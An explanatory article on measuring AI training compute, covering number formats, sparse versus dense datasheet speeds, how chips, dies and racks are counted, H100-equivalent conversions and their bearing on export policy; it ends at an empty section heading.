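# How AI training compute is measured and compared across chip generations

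## Training compute, AI chips and the need for a common unit

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Today's models are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program repeatedly runs data through the network, measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single multiplication or addition. Floating-point numbers are stored in a form of scientific notation, as a few digits plus an exponent.

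FLOP/s, with the slash, means operations per second, and it relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. People state the size of a training run in FLOP because a run ends and has a total, but they use a rate for a data center, which serves many runs over years. Usage is inconsistent. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, gives speeds in "PFLOPS" on its product pages, but its researchers write in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) that a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of "yottaflops" to train, meaning a total. A yottaFLOP is $10^{24}$ operations, so their range runs from about $10^{25}$ FLOP to past $10^{26}$.

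To get from a speed to a total, multiply by time. Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and run them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Real runs fall well short of peak, so assume 40% of it:

$$10{,}000 \times 9.9\times10^{14} \times 7.8\times10^{6} \times 0.4 \approx 3.1\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Twice as many chips would finish in 45 days if they kept up the same 40%. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and training runs, that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%.

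### Compute, capacity and cost

The word "compute" can mean the total computation that went into one model or the combined speed of all the chips available to a company, and writers often use dollars or megawatts as a proxy for either. One of these quantities can be a poor guide to another, since a company with a million chips may use a tenth of them for its largest training run and the rest for experiments and serving customers. A company may also use chips it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates the compute that developers use, which Epoch keeps separate from the compute they own.

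Cost and power figures need the same care. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments by the five largest chip designers, lists computing power, cost and power draw separately. The cost figures include the purchase price of the chips but not servers, networks or buildings. The power figures are the sum of the chips' rated maximum draw, and the data center around them typically draws about twice as much.

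Training compute, power and budgets also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that frontier training compute grows around 4x a year, while the power needed for training doubles and development budgets grow 2–3x. After three years at those rates, training compute would have risen 64-fold, but someone using megawatts as a proxy for it would report an eightfold rise.

### Number formats

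A chip has a different peak speed for each number format it supports. BF16 stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. FP8 uses eight bits, in two variants that divide them differently. FP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers takes up much less of the chip than one for 16-bit numbers, so designers can fit more circuits, and each number needs half the memory and half the time to fetch. As a rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). But the gain depends on how designers divide the chip's area between number formats. FP4 runs about three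 times as fast as FP8 on Nvidia's B300, and FP8 runs more than four times as fast as BF16 on Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip.

The developer risks rounding error. Nvidia's version of FP4, called NVFP4, groups numbers in blocks of sixteen and gives each block a shared scale, which puts the largest number at or near 6. That number loses little accuracy, but a number in the same block that is one thirtieth its size is rounded to zero. Errors that lean in one direction can add up over a long training run.

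In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia's researchers tested how much training in FP4 harms a model. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), once in FP8 and once mostly in FP4. The FP4 model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The FP4 model did somewhat worse at coding, which the researchers suspect is noise. They kept about 16% of the linear layers (the layers that do the big matrix multiplications) in BF16, because training diverged when all of them were in FP4, meaning that the loss stopped falling and rose.

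Better recipes have not removed that limit. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best techniques of several groups and put all layers of an 8-billion-parameter model in FP4. The model trained for more than 300 billion tokens before it diverged, so a short test would have missed the problem. The largest 4-bit training run that Nvidia knows of produced its own *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. It too has the last 15% of the network, and several other parts, in higher precision. Its loss was on average less than 0.4% worse than in BF16. That figure comes from three short BF16 branches off the main run, which is presumably a weaker check than a second full run but needs less compute.

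A "4-bit" run is therefore a mixture of formats, and no single peak speed describes it. The actual speedup can also be much smaller than the chip's rated speeds suggest. Glenn Lockwood's notes on low-precision training cite an Nvidia estimate that FP8 sped up the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by only 38% over BF16, although the chip's rated speed is twice as high in FP8. And outsiders often cannot tell which format a developer used. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identifies the format for 272 of 837 notable models, based on a search of their papers and code.

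Number formats also affect price comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an H100 cost six times as much at release as Nvidia's 2016 P100 and performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Together, those figures imply that the H100 is about a hundred times as fast. The P100 reached about 19 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 is roughly a hundred times as fast as that in FP8 but only about 50 times as fast in BF16, so about half of the gain seems to come from using 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers.

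### The chips

The table gives peak speeds for Nvidia's recent chips in petaFLOP/s ($10^{15}$ operations per second). These are dense figures, which count every operation. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists speeds twice as high, which apply only to suitably sparse data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from the memory beside it, given here in terabytes per second.

| Chip | Generation (year of its first chip) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
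|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere (2020) | 0.31 | – | – | 2.0 |
| H100 | Hopper (2022) | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 3.35 |
| H200 | Hopper (2022) | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 4.8 |
| B200 | Blackwell (2024) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 8 |
| GB200, per GPU | Blackwell (2024) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 8 |
| GB300, per GPU | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Rubin | Rubin (2026) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19–22 |

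GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the kind of chip Nvidia's AI chips descend from. GB200 and GB300 are modules that join two GPUs to a general-purpose processor, and 72 of the GPUs fill a rack. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* that the GB300 has higher FP4 speed and more memory than the GB200, but the same FP8 and BF16 speeds. Nvidia lists Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second on its page for the 72-GPU rack and as 22 terabytes per second, marked as preliminary, on its page for the eight-GPU server.

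Four designers supply most of the AI chips that don't come from Nvidia. Google makes the TPU, mainly for its own data centers, Amazon makes Trainium, and AMD sells the Instinct series. Huawei makes the Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all the others. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia and these four companies had together delivered about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Around half of the chips were Nvidia's, and they supplied over 66% of the total computing power.

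### Why a count of chips no longer works

Half the units can supply two thirds of the computing power, so a chip count can mislead. Counting worked tolerably well while most large developers trained on the same one or two chip models, but several generations are now in use together. By January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The mix of Google's TPUs changed too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled.

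Even the meaning of "GPU" has changed. Wccftech, a hardware news site, described the upcoming Rubin rack as the NVL144, with 3.6 exaFLOP/s ($3.6\times10^{18}$) in FP4. Nvidia now sells a rack with the same speed under the name NVL72. Each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and the 144 in the old name was the number of pieces in the rack.

Megawatts are no better as a common unit. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with a combined 160 exaFLOP/s in BF16 and 700 in FP8. If a data center draws twice its chips' rated power, the same 100 megawatts would run about 71,000 H100s at 700 watts each, for about 71 exaFLOP/s in BF16 and 141 in FP8. The Rubin data center would have far fewer chips but be more than twice as fast in BF16 and about five times as fast in FP8.

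To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert each fleet into an equivalent number of one reference chip, usually the H100. They multiply the number of chips of each type by the ratio of that chip's peak speed to the reference chip's. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a number of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a total in operations per second. In its records, 147,645 A100s from early 2022 count as 46,554 H100-equivalents.

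Forecasters use the converted figures to follow the whole industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Governments need to measure both chip speed and the total compute used to train a model. US export rules multiply a chip's operations per second by the bit width of the format and place controls on chips that score 4,800 or more. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP pose systemic risk, and California's SB 53 covers models above $10^{26}$. Officials can also use converted figures to gauge illicit trade in many kinds of chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

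IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that policy debates focus too much on the speed of single chips. It considers performance per dollar more important because buyers can often network slower chips into a larger cluster. By that measure, advanced Hopper chips reach about 70% of Blackwell's level for training. Investors also care about cost, since chips and the computing time on them account for 54% to 62% of all spending at the AI companies for which Epoch AI has breakdowns. Chip makers offer their own conversions between chips. Nvidia, for example, advertises that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 for the same training job.

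### How fast the chips have improved

Any reference chip becomes outdated, and Del Sozzo and colleagues have measured how quickly. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve, $Y = \alpha e^{\beta t}$, to each measure, which gives a doubling time of $\ln 2/\beta$. Peak 16-bit speed rose 62.3% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth rose 22.6% a year, doubling about every 3.4 years. For only the fastest chip of each year, the doubling times are shorter, at 1.32 years for speed and 2.68 years for bandwidth, but bandwidth still grows more slowly.

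The gap, which engineers call the memory wall, matters because a chip cannot multiply numbers until they arrive from memory. Across the whole set, the arithmetic a chip can do for each byte it fetches has grown by about 32% a year. Software has to do more arithmetic with each byte, or the extra arithmetic units sit idle.

The smooth curve doesn't show some jumps in speed. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the older ones. Nvidia introduced its first dedicated matrix units in 2017. Earlier Epoch AI studies found that 16-bit speed grew only 36% a year, but they covered a wider mix of devices and put matrix units in a separate series. Epoch AI's current figure for machine-learning performance per chip, roughly 1.6x a year since 2015, is close to that of Del Sozzo and colleagues.

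Nvidia claims much faster growth. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive Jensen Huang, has AI performance rising 1,000-fold between 2016 and 2024, from 19 trillion FLOP/s to 20,000 trillion. But the 2016 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the 2024 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic (FP4) on sparse data. Dividing by four for the shorter format and by two for sparsity leaves a rise of about 130-fold, which is still over 80% a year.

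The 102-chip study predates Rubin, which breaks the pattern. Compared with a GPU in a GB200, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast in BF16 and 3.5 times as fast in FP8, with at least 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth has therefore grown more than 16-bit speed in this generation, but less than 8-bit speed.

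## What a chip's published peak speed includes

Chip makers calculate a peak speed from the design of the chip. They take the number of multiplications its circuits can do on each tick of the clock, count two operations for each (the multiplication and the addition that goes with it) and multiply by the number of ticks per second. For Rubin, SemiAnalysis gives 224 processing blocks, each of which can do 32,768 of these multiply-and-add steps per tick in FP4, and a clock of 2.38 billion ticks per second:

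$$224 \times 32{,}768 \times 2 \times 2.38\times10^{9} \approx 3.5\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The result matches the 35 petaFLOP/s on Nvidia's specification sheet. The same calculation for BF16 gives about 4.4 petaFLOP/s, but Nvidia rates the chip at 4. The calculation assumes that every circuit is busy on every clock cycle and that the clock never slows. It leaves out time spent waiting for memory, exchanging data with other chips or doing anything except matrix multiplication.

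### The rows of a datasheet

Nvidia's table for the H100 lists a peak speed for each number format. The top rows cover the long formats that scientists use for simulations, such as 64-bit numbers (FP64), at 34 to 67 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). The rows that matter for AI list 989 teraFLOP/s for TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, 1,979 for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8. The last row lists 3,958 for INT8, in "TOPS" rather than "teraFLOPS" because INT8 stores whole numbers.

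According to a footnote in another version of the datasheet, the asterisk on all four of those rows means the speeds are sparse. The dense speeds are 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. Both numbers also appear in the table as sparse speeds, 989 for TF32 and 1,979 for BF16, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed and so does sparsity. A figure of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100, quoted alone, could therefore be its sparse BF16 speed or its dense FP8 speed.

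Nvidia's Blackwell datasheet of October 2025 also lists sparse speeds. For each GPU in a GB200, it gives 5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 10 in FP8 and 20 in FP4. The dense speeds, given in a footnote as half these, are also listed on SemiAnalysis's benchmark site. In the column for a whole rack, Nvidia gives both the sparse and dense speeds for FP4, as "1,440 | 720". Directly below, it gives only the sparse speed for FP8, which is also 720.

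The 31 terabytes of "fast memory" listed for the rack include about 17 terabytes that belong to the general-purpose processors, so the GPUs have only 13.5 terabytes.

The table below gives both speeds per GPU, in petaFLOP/s. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

| GPU | BF16, dense / sparse | FP8, dense / sparse | FP4, dense / sparse | Memory | NVLink bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
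| H100 (SXM) | 0.99 / 1.98 | 1.98 / 3.96 | – | 80 GB | 0.9 TB/s |
| B200 | 2.25 / 4.5 | 4.5 / 9 | 9 / 18 | 180 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| GB200, per GPU | 2.5 / 5 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 20 | 186 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| GB300, per GPU | 2.5 / 5 | 5 / 10 | 15 / 20 | 288 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 4 / – | 17.5 / – | 35 / 50 | 288 GB | 3.0 TB/s |

For the last two chips, halving the sparse FP4 figure doesn't give the dense speed. Nvidia lists 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 1,080 dense for a GB300 rack, a dense speed three quarters of the sparse one. Compared with the GB200, Nvidia raised the dense speed by half and left the sparse speed unchanged. A reader who halved the GB300's sparse figure would get 10 petaFLOP/s per GPU instead of 15 and miss that improvement.

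Newer chips are also not faster in every number format. A GB200 rack does 720 quadrillion INT8 operations per second, but the newer GB300 rack does only 24 quadrillion. Rubin's dense INT8 speed in Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet is 250 trillion operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's. A program that compares chips using the "8-bit" row of a spreadsheet might mistakenly rank Rubin as the slower AI chip.

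### Structured sparsity

The sparse figures for the H100 and Blackwell depend on a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. In every group of four neighboring weights (the parameters a layer multiplies its input by), at least two must be zero. If the four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.02 and 0.6, the developer sets the two smallest to zero, and the chip stores only 0.9 and 0.6, along with their positions. It then picks the two matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four.

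Nvidia's peak speed for sparse calculations is double its dense figure because it also counts the multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The circuits don't do any more multiplications per second. The chip can skip zeros only if they follow a set pattern, with two in every group of four weights.

A developer who wants this speedup usually trains the model normally, removes half the weights and then trains a little more to recover the lost accuracy. That can be worthwhile for a model that will serve many users, but the weights are removed too late to speed up the main training run. Imposing the pattern from the start is harder, because the program would have to choose which weights to drop before training has determined which ones matter, and the choice can keep changing as the weights change.

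Zeros among the weights also speed up training by less than the 2x in the headline figure. Training does three matrix multiplications of about equal size for each layer: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how to change the weights. The third doesn't use the weights, so zeros among them don't speed it up. The second uses the transposed weight matrix, and a pattern of zeros that holds along the rows may not hold down the columns, so this multiplication may not run faster either. Training speeds up by at most 1.2x if only the first multiplication runs twice as fast, and by at most 1.5x if the first two do.

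On its Rubin page, Nvidia labels the sparse FP4 speed of 50 petaFLOP/s "inference", which means running a finished model, and the dense speed of 35 petaFLOP/s "training". The dense figure is almost always the right one for estimating training compute.

The word "sparse" has two other uses that cause confusion. People call mixture-of-experts models sparse because each token passes through only part of the network, but the chip does ordinary dense arithmetic on that part. The word is also used for Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s, although that figure no longer depends on the 2:4 pattern. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia replaced the pattern with a new version of its Transformer Engine circuitry. Nvidia says this hardware applies "adaptive compression" while preserving accuracy. If it works that well on ordinary models, the 50 petaFLOP/s figure would be more useful in practice than earlier sparse figures,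 at least for inference.

### False ratios

Sparsity doesn't affect the ratio between two chips' speeds if both figures include it. In FP8, a GPU in a GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, whether one compares the dense figures (5,000 and 1,979) or the sparse ones (10,000 and 3,958). Dividing the GB200's sparse figure by the H100's dense one gives 5.1, and dividing the GB200's dense figure by the H100's sparse one gives 1.3. Two people using the same datasheets could therefore disagree by a factor of four about the speedup.

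Published comparisons sometimes divide one chip's sparse speed by another's dense speed. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, the news site Tom's Hardware reported 50 petaFLOP/s for inference, "5x that of Blackwell GB200", and 35 petaFLOP/s for training, or 3.5x. The inference ratio can only come from dividing Rubin's sparse 50 by the GB200's dense 10, since dividing by the GB200's sparse 20 would give 2.5x. The training ratio uses dense speeds for both chips.

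The 5x ratio is arguably fair, since few developers used the old sparsity and Nvidia expects them to use the new compression. Nvidia also discloses the mismatch in some places, such as a note under one chart in its June datasheet, which specifies sparse FP4 for the Rubin server and dense FP4 for the B200 server. But the ratio doesn't apply to training, and people tend to quote it without the note.

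### Die, GPU, superchip or rack

Comparing two published speeds also requires knowing how much hardware each one covers. A die is a single piece of silicon. A Blackwell GPU has two dies in one package, connected by a 10-terabyte-per-second link, and software treats them as one GPU. "GB200" strictly refers to a module with two of these GPUs, which Nvidia calls a superchip. A GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips.

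| Unit | Blackwell GPUs | BF16 dense | FP8 dense | FP4 dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | ½ | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| GPU package | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| GB200 superchip | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 180 | 360 | 720 |

Nvidia's GB200 page lists speeds for the rack and the superchip, but not for a single GPU. So "20 petaFLOPS" for a GB200 in FP4 could be the dense speed of a superchip or the sparse speed of one of its GPUs.

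Jensen Huang has also counted dies. In late 2025 he presented a chart saying that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October, excluding China. Epoch AI concludes from the slide's small print, "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip", that the 6 million were dies, or 3 million packages. A Hopper GPU has a single die, so the 4 million Hoppers were 4 million packages, and Nvidia had shipped fewer Blackwell packages than Hopper packages.

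Nvidia's accounts support Epoch AI's reading. Epoch AI puts the price of a GPU in a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000, so 6 million packages would have brought in about $200 billion even at the lowest price. Nvidia reported $111 billion of revenue from AI computing hardware and related services between February and October 2025, including sales of Hopper chips, and about $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter before. That total is consistent with sales of 3 million packages but too low for 6 million. Epoch AI estimates 2.54 million, using a model based on revenue.

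Multiplying the 6 million by the speed of a full GPU would overstate Nvidia's Blackwell output by a factor of two. Readers can also mistake the speed of a very large system for that of one chip. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia showed a picture of the Rubin die next to a speed of 2 zettaFLOP/s ($2\times10^{21}$), and ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reminded readers that this was for a 100-megawatt data center. Dividing that speed by Nvidia's estimate of 40,000 GPUs gives the familiar 50 petaFLOP/s each.

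### Variants under one name

Nvidia sells most of its chips in several versions. The H100 in most comparisons is the SXM version, a module that can draw up to 700 watts and is made for servers with fast links between the GPUs. The PCIe version is a card that fits an ordinary server slot and draws at most half as much power. Nvidia lists its peak FP8 speed (sparse) as 3,026 teraFLOP/s, 24% lower than the SXM version's 3,958.

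A third version, the H100 NVL, combines several of these problems. An older Nvidia datasheet listed it at 7,916 teraFLOP/s in FP8, twice the speed of the SXM. According to the footnotes, that figure was preliminary, assumed sparsity and covered two cards joined together. Nvidia now lists a single card at 3,341 teraFLOP/s, about 16% below the old figure per card. A single card's dense speed is about 1,670 teraFLOP/s, so the original figure was 4.7 times what one card can do in dense arithmetic.

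The differences within Blackwell are smaller. By the datasheet's figures, a GPU in a GB200 is 11% faster than a standalone B200, and its power limit is 1,200 watts instead of 1,000. The extra speed presumably comes from a faster clock, which needs more power. The B100 is a cut-down version. The server vendor Exxact lists eight of them at 112 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity, which is 7 per GPU without sparsity, or 30% below a GPU in a GB200.

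These gaps affect estimates of total computing power less than counting dies as GPUs does. Epoch AI applies the GB200 and GB300 specifications to all Blackwell chips because most buyers choose the 72-GPU racks. If a fifth of those chips were standalone B200s and B300s, the total would be about 2% too high. The version can matter more for a single cluster. Operators can also set a chip's power limit below the maximum, and the chip may then have to run at a lower clock speed than the one used to calculate its rated speed.

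### Specifications that change

Nvidia announces specifications well before it ships a chip in volume, and some of them change. Its June 2026 datasheet gave preliminary figures for Rubin of 22 terabytes per second for memory bandwidth and 3.6 for NVLink. The current page for the 72-GPU rack lists 19.2 and 3.0, which are 13% and 17% lower. Networking bandwidth between racks rose from 0.4 to 0.45 terabytes per second per GPU, and the rack's arithmetic speeds did not change.

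The memory speed also comes from a simple calculation. Rubin has eight stacks of memory with 2,048 data connections each. At about 9.4 billion bits per second per connection, the total is 19.2 terabytes per second. The original figure of 22 terabytes per second would have needed about 10.75 billion bits per second per connection.

Nvidia did not announce the change. Trade publications noticed it in October, and a company representative told Wccftech that the earlier numbers were "preliminary architectural targets" and that the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production. Nvidia also maintains that the outside benchmarks it cites already ran at 19.2. If so, the revision affects forecasts based on the older number but not those benchmark results.

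The published memory bandwidth of the eight-GPU Rubin server may have fallen by a larger percentage than the rack's. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), a blog post that compares old and new product tables, reports a fall from 176 to 130 terabytes per second for the server. It also reports small cuts in arithmetic speed, from 280 to 270 petaFLOP/s in FP4 training and from 140 to 130 in FP8. Some of Nvidia's pages still give conflicting figures, so these numbers are less certain than those for the rack.

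Conversion into H100-equivalents uses only arithmetic speed, so the rack's revision would not change the result, even though the chip will be slower than planned at memory-limited work. Older figures also remain published. The text of Nvidia's H100 page still lists memory bandwidth as 3 terabytes per second, while the table further down lists 3.35.

### A checklist for peak figures

1. **Find the number format.** If a figure has no format beside it, compare it with the other rows of the datasheet, and expect more than one match.
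2. **Look for "sparse", "with sparsity" or an asterisk.** Use the dense figure for training. Halve the sparse one for the H100, B200 and GB200, but look up the dense FP4 figure for the GB300 and Rubin.
3. **Work out how much hardware the figure covers.** Divide by the number of GPU packages, and check whether the writer counted dies.
4. **Identify the version and its power limit.** "H100" alone leaves a range of about 24%, and "Blackwell" a wider one.
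5. **Check the date.** Treat anything marked preliminary as a target, and go back to Nvidia's current page before using a number from launch coverage.
6. **For a ratio, repeat all of this for the second chip.** A ratio is sound only if both figures have the same format, the same treatment of sparsity and the same unit of hardware.

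## How chips are converted into H100-equivalents

The formula for H100-equivalents (H100e) uses the peak speeds of both chips in the same number format:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak speed of the chip}}{\text{peak speed of an H100}}$$

A GPU in a GB200 does 5,000 teraFLOP/s in dense FP8 and an H100 does 1,979, so 100,000 of these GPUs come to

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{5{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 253{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

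Misidentifying the hardware changes the result. The 100,000 units equal 505,000 H100s if they are superchips with two GPUs each, but 227,000 if they are standalone B200s. Dividing by the speed of the PCIe version of the H100 instead of the SXM version gives 330,000.

A mixed fleet's total in H100-equivalents is the sum of the totals for each type of chip. The table shows this calculation for an invented fleet of 300,000 chips, with speeds in trillions of dense 8-bit operations per second. The A100 has no FP8 hardware, so its figure is for INT8.

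| Chip | Number | 8-bit speed | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 50,000 | 624 | 0.32 | 15,800 |
| H100 | 100,000 | 1,979 | 1 | 100,000 |
| GB200, per GPU | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 252,700 |
| TPU v7 | 50,000 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 116,600 |
| Total | 300,000 | | | 485,000 |

The A100s are a sixth of the chips but supply only 3% of the computing power, while the GB200s are a third of the chips and supply just over half of the power.

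Published totals can be checked by dividing them by the number of chips and comparing the result with the figure for a single chip. Epoch AI counts the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. A TPU v7 counts as only 2.3, so the shipments probably included a faster chip, unless rounding explains the difference.

### Why 8-bit speeds

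Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit speeds because it understands that 8-bit formats are now common both for running models and for training at the major AI companies. In practice, it takes a chip's highest rating in any format of 8 bits or more. Its older work used 16-bit speeds. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) converted Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs by the 16-bit speed of their matrix units.

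The change made no difference for most chips. The A100, H100, GB200 and TPU v7 all run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so the ratios between their speeds are the same in both formats. The fleet in the table totals 485,000 H100e with either format.

Google's TPU v4 is an exception because Google rates it at 275 trillion operations per second in both BF16 and INT8. It therefore counts as 0.28 of an H100 in 16-bit but 0.14 in 8-bit, which makes older totals for Google hard to compare with newer ones. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported an Epoch AI estimate that the company's TPUs equaled at least 600,000 H100s. If 200,000 of those equivalents had been TPU v4s rated in 16-bit, switching to 8-bit would have reduced the total to 500,000 with no change in the number of chips.

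The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, is a smaller case of the same problem. Press reports put it at 512 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 345 trillion in FP16. Epoch AI uses the INT8 figure and gets 0.26 of an H100, but the FP16 figure would give 0.35. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch assumes the chip is about twice as fast in INT8 as in FP16, which makes it roughly 0.8 of an H100.

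Those chips make up a small part of the world's computing power, but Rubin will probably make up a larger part. It does 17.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 4 in BF16, so it counts as 8.8 H100s in 8-bit and 4.0 in 16-bit. A company with a million Rubin GPUs would have 8.8 million H100e by Epoch's rule, but a developer who trained on them in BF16 would have the equivalent of 4 million H100s. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit hardly mattered when most of the world's chips were Hoppers and A100s. As Rubin ships in volume, that choice could change estimates of a company's compute by a factor of about two.

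The choice between 8-bit formats also matters, because Nvidia's newest chips are much slower in INT8 than in FP8. A GPU in a GB300 counts as 2.53 H100s in FP8 but only 0.17 in INT8. Epoch avoids this problem by using the highest rating.

### Counting Blackwell chips in FP4

The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so there is no like-for-like ratio in that format. Some comparisons instead divide the new chip's FP4 speed by the H100's FP8 speed. For a GPU in a GB200, the result is 10,000 / 1,979, or about 5, which is double the 8-bit ratio. For a GPU in a GB300, it is 7.6.

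Comparing each chip in its fastest format is fair if a developer can do the whole job in FP4 on the new chip and gets an equally good model. For training, that assumption is too generous. In Nvidia's test with a 12-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept about 16% of the linear layers in BF16. Suppose those layers do 16% of the arithmetic and every layer runs at the chip's peak speed. A GPU in a GB200 would then average

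$$\frac{1}{0.84/10{,}000 + 0.16/2{,}500} \approx 6{,}800\ \text{teraFLOP/s}$$

The overall speed is 3.4 times the H100's FP8 speed, rather than 5 times, because the slow 16% of the work takes up 43% of the time. The same calculation for a GB300 gives 4.2 times instead of 7.6. Both figures are probably too high, because several other parts of the model also stay in longer number formats.

The number format also affects how much of a fleet's computing power is attributed to its newest chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) uses the example of xAI's Colossus data center, which had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025. Measured in FP8, the Hoppers supplied 72.5% of its total of 276,000 H100e. Rating the GB200s in FP4 lowers the Hoppers' share to 57% and raises the total to 352,000 H100e.

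The Institute for Progress mostly uses FP8. Industry experts told its researchers that AI companies were not yet getting the extra FP4 speed of Blackwell chips in training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for instance, mixes 4-bit numbers with longer ones, so the arithmetic has to run on the chips' FP8 circuits. Hopper chips can also get part of the benefit of FP4 by storing a model's weights in FP4 and calculating in FP8, which halves the data they fetch from memory for each weight.

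Since December 2025, Nvidia has trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in FP4, so a ratio based on FP8 may now understate Blackwell's advantage over the H100 for developers who can copy that method. For companies that don't disclose their formats, 8-bit still seems the safer assumption.

### FP4 and the US lead over China

The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if developers use FP8, and 49 times as much if they can use FP4 at scale.

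The estimate counts everything in B300s running in FP8. Once FP4 is usable, each B300 counts as three, since it is three times as fast in that format. Huawei's chips and Nvidia's Hoppers get no such increase because they cannot calculate in 4 bits. Nvidia makes up 63% of US production in the model. A further 7% stands for half of Google's TPUs, which support 4-bit whole numbers that are useful for running models but not for training them. If 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of those TPUs, the US total grows by a factor of

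$$0.63 \times 3 + 0.07 \times 2 + 0.30 = 2.33$$

and 21 times 2.33 is 49. The whole difference between the two estimates therefore comes from how the model counts the same chips.

The policy question was whether to allow exports of the H200. With unrestricted exports, the US lead shrinks to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in FP8, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with FP4, depending on how many chips China buys. (The report's summary puts the lowest figure at 1.2.) The number format changes the lead by a factor of about two, but exports reduce it by a factor of at least five in either format, so the argument that exports would erode the lead doesn't depend on the format.

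In an earlier report, the institute put the lead at 31 times. It had used total processing performance, the measure in US export rules.

### Total processing performance

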